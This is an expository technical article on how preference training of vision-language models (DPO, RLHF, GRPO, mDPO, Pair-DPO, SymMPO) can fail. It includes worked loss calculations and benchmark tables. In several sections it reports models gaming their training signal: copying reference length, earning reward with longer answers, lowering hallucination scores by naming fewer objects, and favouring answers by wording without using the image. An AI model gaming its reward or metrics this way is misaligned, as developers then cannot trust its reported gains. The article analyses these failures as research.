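# Failure modes of preference optimisation for vision-language models

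## How image-text models are trained on preferences

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. Preference optimisation is a late stage of its training. Developers collect preference pairs, each with two answers to the same question about the same image, one marked chosen and the other rejected. They then train the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The usual aim is to make the model describe images more faithfully.

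Training can succeed by its own measure and still miss that aim. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method explained below, to train models that answer questions about medical scans. Expert comparisons are expensive, so medical projects often take the dataset's reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own output as the rejected one. The references tend to be short and structured, while the outputs tend to be long and explanatory. Models trained on such pairs copied the length of the references. Their reward accuracy, roughly the share of pairs on which the training objective scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, rose, but their medical accuracy did not. The models could learn to separate the two answers by style alone,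 without reading the scans any better.

### The parts of the model

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors. A connector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model reads the result together with the question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LLaVA, the open model used in many of the experiments in this field, has CLIP as its encoder, Vicuna as its language model and, in its first version, a single linear layer as its connector (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*).

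Preference training often leaves the encoder unchanged. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues froze both the encoder and the connector to preserve what the model had already learned about perception, and trained only small matrices added to the language model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) updated the weights of a two-billion-parameter model but froze its encoder, also called the vision tower. Training with a frozen encoder can change how the rest of the model uses the encoder's features, but it cannot make the encoder pick up details it used to miss.

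Freezing the vision encoder is common practice, but the evidence has not settled whether it is better than training it. In *MCM-DPO* (2025), a study of writing alt text for web images, human raters favoured a model with a trainable encoder over one with a frozen encoder by 21 percentage points. The encoder was trainable or frozen in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the preference stage.

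### From imitation to preference pairs

Before preference training, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce demonstration answers. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters, was trained on 558,000 image-text pairs and then on 665,000 instruction examples. Sun and colleagues argue that the people who write demonstrations don't know what the model can detect in an image, so copying their answers teaches it to guess about what it can't detect. Supervised fine-tuning also gives the model no examples of answers to avoid.

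Preference pairs can come from comparing answers or correcting them. Sun and colleagues took 10,000 held-out conversations, sampled new final answers from their fine-tuned model, and asked crowdworkers which answer had fewer hallucinations (claims the image does not support). If the answers tied, the crowdworkers chose the more helpful one. Collecting these preferences cost $3,000. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct the wrong segments of an answer and leave the rest alone. The answers, drawn from 1,400 prompts, averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. The original is the rejected answer in each pair, and the corrected version is the chosen one.

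Pairs of this kind are on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model that will train on them or are light edits of its answers. Other pairs are off-policy. *MM-RLHF* (2025), for instance, drew its answers from strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B, so they are off-policy for any other model. The same pair can be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. The *RLHF-V* corrections started from answers by a model called Muffin, so they were off-policy when *MCM-DPO* used them to train LLaVA-1.6.

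Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into the behaviour people want, shallow regularities that correlate with the label (such as certain words), and random variation in phrasing. A light edit keeps the shallow regularities and random variation small. Pairing a terse reference with a chatty model output makes the shallow regularities large, as happened in the medical case.

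### Reward models and reinforcement learning

The older way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give as the standard account of paired choices. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the difference in scores. With an image $m$, a question $q$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

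$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid m,q)=\frac{e^{r(m,q,y^+)}}{e^{r(m,q,y^+)}+e^{r(m,q,y^-)}}=\sigma\big(r(m,q,y^+)-r(m,q,y^-)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73.

Developers first train a separate reward model to score the chosen answer in each pair above the rejected one. They then have the vision-language model write answers and use a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, grows as the model departs from the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training.

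Sun and colleagues tried this on LLaVA in 2023 and saw a failure related to the medical one. Plain RLHF raised their 7B model's score from 86.3 to 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general conversation, but left it at 1.8 out of 6 on their hallucination test. They attributed the lack of improvement on hallucination to the model earning reward with longer answers instead of more accurate ones, whereas the shortcut in the medical case was to write less. Their modified version gave the reward model captions and other known facts about the image and penalised length, and the hallucination score rose to 2.1.

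### Direct preference optimisation

DPO drops the separate reward model. The penalised objective of RLHF has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid m,q)=\frac{1}{Z(m,q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)\,e^{\,r(m,q,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z$ a normalising sum over every possible answer. Nobody can compute $Z$, but solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and $Z$ is the same for both answers in a pair. Put the two rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and it cancels. Replacing the ideal $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, leaves the DPO loss:

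$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid m,q)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms is an implicit reward, equal to $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO has a practical advantage because it keeps two models in memory, while RLHF needs four. However, standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and does not generate new ones during training.

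In a made-up preference pair about a chest X-ray, the chosen answer places an opacity in the left lower lobe and the rejected answer places it in the right. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −12 and −11, so it rates the rejected answer as more likely. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Later the model gives log-probabilities of −8 and −17. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for the chosen answer and 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 for the rejected one. The margin is now 1.0, $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.731, and the loss has dropped to 0.313.

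The constant $\beta$ sets how far the model must move from its reference to reach a given margin. A margin of 1 requires a combined shift of 10 in log-probability when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 2 when it is 0.5. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from its reference before the loss becomes small. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues used 0.1, a common value.

*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) defines reward accuracy as the fraction of pairs whose margin has the correct sign. A pair can meet this standard while the model still favours the wrong answer, because reward accuracy measures change relative to the reference, on supplied answers. Suppose that early in training the model above gives −11.7 to the left lobe and −11.1 to the right. The margin is +0.04, so the pair counts as a success, although the model still assigns the wrong answer almost twice the probability of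 the correct one. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* treats a higher reward-accuracy curve as a sign of effectiveness, but the medical result is a good reason not to rely on that.

*ACPO* (2026) points out that the implicit reward also scales with the length of the answer, because it is a sum over tokens. If the log-probability of every token rises by 0.1 and $\beta=0.1$, the reward is 1.0 for a 100-token answer and 0.05 for a five-token answer.

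The image $m$ appears in all four probabilities of the loss, but the formula does not require the margin to depend on it. A preference pair influences training less as its margin grows.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without pairs. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers, a reward function scores them, and training reinforces whatever scored above the group's average. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-Rethinker*, use it for visual reasoning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The advantage of answer $i$, the number that scales its update, is

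$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

With checkable answers, this method takes its reward from a known solution instead of a comparison between two answers, so it is not strictly preference training. It belongs here because it can stall in a similar way. When all eight answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group yields no reward gradient.

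Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's score without improving its use of the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) found that in long training runs on real images, benchmark accuracy rose from 0.175 to about 0.44, while accuracy on a separate test of visual grounding ended at about 0.41, below the untrained model's 0.455. In a different comparison, the grounding of a larger 7B model did improve.

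### What the hallucination tests measure

Yu and colleagues define hallucination as any statement that the image does not support, such as a missing object or a wrong colour, count, position or action. Of the segments their annotators corrected, only 41 per cent concerned objects, yet most of the standard automatic tests count only objects.

MMHalBench, by Sun and colleagues, is broader. It covers eight question types with 96 open-ended questions, which they selected because an early LLaVA model hallucinated on them. The language model GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 and flags hallucinations, using a list of object categories and a human-written answer instead of the image. Sun and colleagues report 94 per cent agreement with human judgments for the two models they checked. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable on the same benchmark because the text annotations are incomplete, so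 they used human raters for the hallucination rate. With 96 questions, one answer changes that rate by about a percentage point. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

Object HalBench has a model describe images in detail and compares the objects it names with the labelled contents of each image. Its scores come from CHAIR, a metric that *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced in two versions. CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are false. CHAIRs, in its current use, is the share of responses with at least one false mention. AMBER applies a variant of CHAIR to 1,004 images and adds coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the description names. POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, with 9,000 questions in its version on COCO, a large set of labelled photographs. It is easy to score,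 but Sun and colleagues note that a model's yes/no answers can be inconsistent with its descriptions.

The tests do not always agree about the same training run. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, trained two models with ordinary DPO on 10,000 pairs:

| Measure | Bunny-v1.0-3B | after DPO | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench score (higher is better) | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.19 | 2.14 |
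| MMHalBench hallucination rate | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Object HalBench CHAIRs, % | 43.0 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Object HalBench CHAIRi, % | 8.9 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 13.0 |
| AMBER CHAIR, % | 9.8 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| AMBER coverage, % (higher is better) | 75.6 | 74.1 | 51.8 | 55.1 |

DPO improved LLaVA's CHAIR scores, but the model hallucinated on roughly eight more of the 96 MMHalBench questions. Bunny's MMHalBench hallucination rate and CHAIRs score changed only slightly, in opposite directions.

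Another weakness of CHAIR is that a model can lower its score by naming fewer objects. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) examined four public models that other groups had built by preference training LLaVA-1.5-7B. CHAIRi fell in all four, from 14.4 per cent to between 3.4 and 12.1. The share of real objects that the captions named also fell, from 80.5 per cent to between 65.1 and 76.2, and no model improved significantly on a score that combined the two measures. Lee then made the original model end its captions sooner, without any training, until it named as few of the real objects as each trained model did. For three of the four, this reproduced 58 to 86 per cent of the improvement in CHAIRi. Some of the gain was real, since the best of them, RLAIF-V, stayed 4.3 to 5.0 points ahead of the shortened captions.

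## Theory: how the loss can fall without the image being used

Like the CHAIR scores, the DPO loss can improve for the wrong reason, because it depends on the image only through the probabilities of two written answers. If the chosen and rejected answers differ consistently in wording, the model can lower the loss by learning that difference, without using the image.

### Splitting the reward

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, make this precise for models that answer questions about pathology slides, which are very large scans of tissue sections. Their method, Pair-DPO, rests on splitting an answer's implicit reward in two. Write $h(m,y)$ for the implicit reward of answer $y$ on image $m$, and $c$ for the context that a group of images has in common. Then

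$$h(m,y)=t(y,c)+v(y,m,c)$$

The first part, $t$, is the same for every image in the group. In the pathology work, the context includes the question, its answer options, the type of cancer and the institution that supplied the tissue, so $t$ includes the effects of how common a finding is in that cancer and even of the institution's staining style. Ordinary photographs in a group often share only the question, in which case $t$ is the effect of the text alone. The second part, $v$, is whatever depends on the particular image.

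We can split the reward into $t$ and $v$ in more than one way. For example, $t$ can be the answer's average reward over all images in the group, and $v$ the difference between its reward for a single image and that average. The cancellations below hold for any such split.

In an ordinary preference pair both answers belong to the same image, so the margin is

$$M=\underbrace{t(y^+,c)-t(y^-,c)}_{\text{text part}}+\underbrace{v(y^+,m,c)-v(y^-,m,c)}_{\text{image part}}$$

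The text part does not cancel, because the two answers are different texts. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-M})$, and it depends only on the sum.

In the earlier chest X-ray pair, "left" is chosen and "right" is rejected. If training teaches the model to favour "left" whatever the scan shows, giving a text part of 4 and an image part of 0, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.018 and the pair counts as correct in the reward accuracy. On a mirrored scan, where "right" is the correct answer, the margin in favour of "left" would still be 4. The loss can fall even when the image part moves the wrong way. With a text part of 4 and an image part of −2, it is 0.127.

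A margin of 4 is not hard to reach. With $\beta=0.1$, two 100-token answers have this margin if the log-probability of every token rises by 0.2 in the chosen answer and falls by 0.2 in the rejected one.

### When the shortcut pays

Across a dataset, the text part lowers the loss only as far as the text predicts the label. If "left" is the chosen answer in half the pairs and "right" in the other half, a fixed preference for "left" lowers the loss on half the pairs but raises it by more on the others, so the best text-only loss stays at 0.693. If a cue in the wording identifies the chosen answer in 90 per cent of pairs, the best text-only margin is 2.2 and the average loss falls to 0.325. The medical pairs that set short references against long model outputs are close to the worst case, since length alone nearly always identifies the chosen answer. Open-ended answers also rarely repeat, so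 a model trained on the same data several times could memorise which text was chosen.

The algebra proves that the loss can fall without the model using the image, but not that this happens in training. A text part of 0 and an image part of 4 give the same loss as any other pair that sums to 4, and at any point the loss has the same slope with respect to both parts. Which part grows depends on which is easier to learn from the data, and the formula doesn't cover that. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the mDPO method, call this failure unconditional preference, meaning a preference between answers that does not depend on the image. They argue that it happens in practice from an experiment in which they trained without the images, not from a derivation.

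One can estimate the two parts by running the model with no image at all. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, write the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities as

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid m,q)}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid q)}+\big[\ell(m,y^+)-\ell(m,y^-)\big],\qquad \ell(m,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}$$

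The first term on the right is the language prior, and the bracket is what the image adds. Unlike the Pair-DPO split, this one describes the model's whole preference instead of the change since the reference model, and it relies on how the model behaves without an image, which may be an unusual input for it.

Feng and colleagues use the formula to define two faults. If removing key content from the image barely changes the gap, then the image's contribution barely changes either, because the language prior is the same in both cases. They call this across-image insensitivity. If the damaged image also gives the model no information about either answer, then the intact image can add almost nothing in favour of the chosen one, which they call within-image insensitivity. The argument is sound up to this point, but they wrongly infer from it that the whole gap must be near zero, and so that an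 ordinary preference term, which widens the gap, will fix the second fault. When the image adds nothing, the gap equals the language prior, which can be large, and the ordinary term can widen it further through the text alone, as in the X-ray example.

### Holding the answer fixed

An image-contrast pair removes the text part by comparing one answer on two images. The image term of mDPO, from Wang and colleagues, is

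$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid m',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid m',q)}\right)$$

where $m'$ is a randomly cropped version of the original image $m$. The question and the answer are the same on both sides, so $t(y^+,c)$ appears twice with opposite signs and drops out. What remains is $v(y^+,m,c)-v(y^+,m',c)$. A model that had learned a text part of 4 and nothing about the images would still have a loss of 0.693 on this term.

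Pair-DPO uses two real images whose correct answers differ. Zhang and colleagues give the question "Is necrosis present in the invasive ductal carcinoma?" and two breast cancer slides, one whose report records necrosis as present and one whose report records it as absent. Call the slides $A$ and $B$ and their correct answers $y_A$ and $y_B$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(h(A,y_A)-h(B,y_A)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(h(B,y_B)-h(A,y_B)\big)$$

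"Present" has to gain more on slide $A$ than on slide $B$, and "absent" has to gain more on $B$ than on $A$. The text part cancels in each comparison. This is also desirable in medicine because Zhang and colleagues regard knowledge of how common a finding is as a legitimate part of diagnosis, and their loss neither rewards nor penalises it.

The second comparison also penalises a shortcut that lowers the mDPO term. Suppose the model learns to make both answers likelier on one image than on the other, at the expense of other wordings, without getting better at telling the two answers apart. If this shifts the margin by 4 in favour of the intact image, the mDPO term falls to 0.018. In Pair-DPO the same shift lowers the loss on one comparison but raises it by more on the other, so the average loss rises from 0.693 to 2.018.

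In practice, neither term is used alone. The full mDPO loss adds the image term to the ordinary DPO loss, and a text part of 4 lowers the ordinary loss as much as before. The main Pair-DPO recipe also trains the model to reproduce correct answers, which it can partly do from the question. The added terms reward use of the image, but the model can still lower the rest of the loss using text alone.

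### Shortcuts inside the image

Cancellation removes only text cues. The model can still lower an image-contrast loss by using any visible difference between the two images, even one irrelevant to the question.

When the rejected image is a damaged copy of the chosen one, a model may reduce the loss by detecting the damage. Feng and colleagues make several copies of an image, mask the same share of each at random, and reject the copy that CLIP rates as least similar to the original. This makes the mask more likely to hide something important, but every rejected image has a mask and no chosen image does, so a model could learn to lower the answer's probability whenever it detects one. Zhang and colleagues adapted mDPO to pathology by deleting the relevant patches of tissue. After training on those pairs alone, the model's answers differed no more between slides with opposite findings than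 they had before (0.067 after training and 0.072 before, where 0 means identical answer probabilities). The researchers suspect that the model learned to detect traces of the deletion, but they did not test that explanation separately.

Generated and retrieved images carry different cues. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, note that a generator working from a caption invents a new background and often a new style, because the caption can't list every detail. A retrieved image shows a different scene. The model can then reject such an image by its style without checking the fact in dispute. The researchers instead edit one detail of the original image and leave the rest unchanged. Of their 19,453 edited samples, 10,632 change an attribute such as colour, 7,993 change whether an object is present, and only 828 change a relation between objects.

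A model may learn too narrow a distinction from a single rejected image, even a well-matched one. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rejected image that shows a green apple. The model might learn to avoid green and still accept a pear, or a scene on the wrong kitchen counter. The proposed method therefore ranks the original above several different images at once. The resulting gradient gives the most weight to the rejected images on which the answer still has a high reward.

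To limit visual cues, Pair-DPO pairs slides of the same cancer type from the same institution, which makes staining and scanner a poor guide. But the slides come from different patients and differ in much besides the finding. Any of those differences can lower the loss on a single pair, although across many pairs only one that correlates with the finding will keep lowering it. The labels also come from pathology reports, which describe the whole specimen, while a slide shows one section of it, so the finding may not be on the slide. In such a pair, only incidental differences can lower the loss.

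### SymMPO and the dispute over cancellation

Some researchers object to image-contrast pairs on different grounds. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, argue that these pairs break the derivation of DPO. The normalising term $\beta\log Z(m,q)$ drops out of the DPO loss only because both answers belong to one image. With two images it leaves a remainder,

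$$k=\beta\log Z(m,q)-\beta\log Z(m',q)$$

and mDPO sets this to zero for every pair. Deng and colleagues make the same complaint.

The remainder does not depend on the parameters being trained, so leaving it out changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction. At the start of training, the mDPO term gives every pair a weight of $\sigma(0)=0.5$. If $k$ were 2, the exact derivation would give $\sigma(-2)=0.12$. The typical size of the error is hard to estimate because $Z$ is unknown, but the error does not give the model a way to lower the loss from the text alone.

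Liu and colleagues avoid the remainder by comparing answers instead of images. Their method, SymMPO, finds a similar image for each original and writes a correct answer for that one too. With the same notation as before, its central term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}}=-\log\sigma\big(h(A,y_A)-h(A,y_B)\big)-\log\sigma\big(h(B,y_B)-h(B,y_A)\big)$$

Each comparison uses only one image, so $Z$ cancels exactly. Deng and colleagues get the same cancellation by putting both images into one input and telling the model which one to answer about.

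The drawback is that the text part is back in each comparison, with opposite signs in the two. This is what Zhang and colleagues mean when they object that SymMPO cancels the prior only in aggregate. They don't work the objection out, but a numerical example shows the problem. A text part of 4 by itself gives a loss of 0.018 on one image and 4.018 on the other. The total is 4.036, well above the starting value of 1.386, so a text preference alone does not lower the loss. But suppose the margin has reached 4 on image $A$ and is still 0 on image $B$. If the model now shifts its text-only preference by 2 towards $y_B$, both margins become 2 and the total loss drops from 0.711 to 0.254, even though the model has learned nothing more about how the images differ.

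Pair-DPO and SymMPO in fact use the same four rewards with the same signs. Add up the two margins in either loss and the result is $h(A,y_A)-h(B,y_A)+h(B,y_B)-h(A,y_B)$. Pair-DPO groups the rewards by answer and SymMPO groups them by image:

| Loss term | Same on both sides of a comparison | Differs | Cancels within a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | image, question | answer | anything that depends only on the image, including $Z$ |
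| mDPO image term | question, answer | original or cropped image | text part |
| Pair-DPO | question, answer, cancer type, institution | slides with opposite findings | text part and shared visual context |
| SymMPO central term | image, question | each image's correct answer | anything that depends only on the image, including $Z$ |

SymMPO cancels the text part only across its two comparisons, and Pair-DPO cancels $Z$ only across its two. Pair-DPO's grouping seems the better choice for the problem of unused images, because changes in the text part don't affect its loss. SymMPO's stricter derivation matters more to someone who wants the result to match the RLHF objective. SymMPO's full loss also keeps an ordinary DPO term, with the text part intact, and adds a penalty that pulls the two margins towards each other.

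How well the images are matched also matters. SymMPO picks the second image by its CLIP similarity, which does not guarantee that the correct answer changes. One of its training examples pairs the question "How do these people know each other?" with two photographs of people at a dining table. Both answers describe the people as family or probably family, and differ mostly in who is present and what is on the table.

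### Pairs that give the vision-related parameters little to learn

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, who are a different group from the one behind Pair-DPO, look at the parameters instead of the margin. They divide the model's parameters into a set that responds mainly to visual evidence, $\theta_1$, and a set that responds mainly to language. Where the encoder is frozen, the first set has to lie in the connector and the language model. The DPO gradient on it is

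$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\Big[\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid m,q)-\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid m,q)\Big]$$

If the two answers pull the vision-related parameters in nearly the same direction, the bracket is close to zero and those parameters hardly change. Zhang and colleagues expect this when the pair consists of a model's answer and the same answer with a few words corrected, because both versions depend on the image to about the same degree. They measure this dependence as the information the visual features give about the answer once the question is known. They propose generating the two answers from different images instead. The chosen answer comes from the original image plus an enlarged crop of the important region, and the rejected answer comes from a copy with that region erased.

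Their theorem implies that the bracket is at most $L\varepsilon$ for lightly edited pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the edit and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change from one answer to another. For pairs generated from enhanced and degraded images, it implies that the bracket is on average at least the gradient size of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and they assume this difference is large.

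Much of this is assumed. The clean division of parameters is a simplification. So is the smooth change of the gradient, because changing one word can reverse what an answer claims about the image. The link between gradient size and dependence on the image appears as a proposition in the main text but as an assumption in the appendix. A further argument, based on Fisher information (a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to its parameters), is labelled "heuristic".

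The most doubtful assumption is that the person or model correcting the answer adds no new visual evidence. The annotators in *RLHF-V* looked at the image to correct the answer, so their edits are where new visual evidence comes in. The bound is also not specific to vision. If the gradient on the language-related parameters is equally smooth, a small edit makes that gradient small too. A small gradient may also still point in a useful direction. When two answers differ only in "left" and "right", the gradient contributions from the words they share tend to cancel, and most of what remains concerns the one word that depends on the image.

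P2-DPO's own pairs are also open to the text shortcut. Training scores both answers on the original image, as in ordinary DPO, however they were generated, so the margin still includes the text part. In the crop-based pairs, the chosen answer also comes from a specially designed prompt, while the rejected one comes from the plain question. If that prompt changes the model's phrasing, the model can learn to distinguish the two answers by phrasing alone.

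## Theory: how the training signal fades or misfires

DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by a weight that falls as the margin grows. A preference that does not depend on the image widens this margin, which lowers the loss but also shrinks the gradient that could have trained the model to use the image. The falling weight can also nearly stop training on a pair while the model still favours the rejected answer. In other conditions, the gradient stays large but moves probability to answers that nobody chose.

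### The weight on each pair

The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(M)$, where $M$ is the margin. Its slope with respect to $M$ is $-(1-\sigma(M))$, which equals $-\sigma(-M)$. Because the reference model is frozen, training can change the margin only through the trained model's two log-probabilities. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma(-M)}_{\text{weight}}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid m,q)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid m,q)\Big]$$

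The bracket sets the direction of the update, which favours the chosen answer and works against the rejected one. The weight sets how much the pair counts:

| Margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When the margin $M$ is large, the weight and the loss are both close to $e^{-M}$, so a pair with a very low loss has almost no influence on training.

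*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced the method, presents this weight as a strength. The weight concentrates training on the pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly, and removing it could make the paper's text-only models degenerate. The margin measures only how far training has moved the two answers apart, however, and fading makes sense if a large margin also means that the model has learned what the pair was supposed to teach.

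If each step changes the margin in proportion to the weight, the time needed to reach a margin $M$ from 0 is proportional to $M+e^M-1$, so going from 4 to 8 takes about 51 times as long as going from 0 to 4. Optimisers such as Adam reduce this slowdown slightly, because they enlarge updates when all recent gradients have been small. But they don't change the pairs' relative weights, so a pair with a weight of 0.018 still has much less influence than one with a weight of 0.5.

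The constant $\beta$ appears both in front of the gradient and inside the weight. At the start of training, the product of $\beta$ and the weight is 0.05 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.25 for $\beta=0.5$, so the larger value gives the stronger push. Once the gap in log-probability has grown by 10, the products are 0.027 and 0.003, so the smaller value gives the stronger push. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, interpret this as an effect of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which, with a larger $\beta$, makes the model catch up faster when it is behind the reference and hold back sooner when it is ahead.

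### How a text shortcut starves the image

Suppose that the wording of two answers is enough to give a pair a margin of 4. Write $T$ for the text part of the margin and $V$ for the image part, so that $M=T+V$. The slope of the loss with respect to the image part is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial V}=-\sigma(-(T+V))$$

The size of the training signal is 0.5 when $T=0$ and $V=0$. When $T=4$ and $V=0$, it is 0.018, about 28 times smaller, although the model has learned nothing more about the image. Learning the shortcut therefore removes most of the gradient from which the model could have learned to read the image.

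A simple example shows how much a text shortcut can slow learning from the image. Assume that the text part of the margin grows nine times as fast as the image part, that these relative speeds stay fixed, and that the wording always identifies the chosen answer. When the total margin reaches 4, the text part is 3.6 and the image part is 0.4. Without the text cue, the image part would have reached 1.6 in the same time. With the cue, it reaches 1.6 only when the total margin is about 16, which takes roughly 200,000 times as long. Real models don't learn at fixed relative speeds, so this figure is only illustrative, but it shows why training for longer is an unpromising remedy.

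The training signal fades less when the cue is unreliable. If the wording identifies the chosen answer in a share $a$ of the pairs, the best text-only margin gives a weight of $1-a$ to the pairs where the cue works and $a$ to those where it misleads. The average weight is therefore $2a(1-a)$, which is 0.18 for a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.02 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. In the 90 per cent case, half of the total weight falls on the tenth of pairs where the cue is wrong and the model needs the image to identify the chosen answer. A dataset builder could preserve more of the signal by including enough counterexamples to every obvious cue, but their weights also fade if the model memorises them.

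The pairs that DPO weights most heavily are also the most likely to be mislabelled. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that DPO makes strong updates when the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one less than the reference model does, and that mislabelled pairs probably fall into this group. A few careless annotations could therefore account for much of the gradient that remains after the model has learned a shortcut.

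An image-contrast term avoids this loss of training signal because a text preference of 4 cancels in its margin, leaving its gradient weight at 0.5. The ordinary DPO term used with it still saturates.

### Premature satisfaction

Saturation can also set in while the model still prefers the wrong answer. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same gap under the reference model. The margin is then

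$$M=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 60 higher than the chosen answer's, training reduces that gap to 10, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The margin is then $0.1\times(-10+60)=5$, so the weight on this pair's gradient is only about 0.007. But the trained model is still about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as likely to produce the rejected answer as the chosen one.

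*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction. The problem affects pairs the paper calls pessimistic, in which the reference model prefers the rejected answer. Under the same fixed-speed assumption, closing the last 10 units of the gap takes about 1.7 times as long as closing the first 50. The paper's remedy is to treat the reference as neutral on such pairs, which would raise the weight in the example to 0.73.

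Whether this counts as a fault depends on what DPO is for. The best solution of the penalised RLHF objective satisfies

$$\Delta^*=\Delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r(m,q,y^+)-r(m,q,y^-)}{\beta}$$

With a reward difference of 5, the example gives $-60+50=-10$, which is the model's current value. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 5 means that 99.3 per cent of raters prefer the chosen answer. Yet at the objective's optimum the rejected answer is still 22,000 times more likely, because the penalty for leaving the reference outweighs the preference. This result is consistent with DPO's derivation, but it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to stop reporting an opacity in the wrong lung.

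Pessimistic pairs are common, at least in text-only data. Yuan and colleagues compared three Llama-3-8B reference models on UltraFeedback, a large set of preferences over text answers. Better-trained references were pessimistic less often, but even the best gave the rejected answer a higher probability in about 45 per cent of pairs. Length may explain some of this, because Yuan and colleagues summed log-probabilities over whole answers. If the average token has a log-probability of −1, a chosen answer 60 tokens longer than the rejected one produces a gap of −60.

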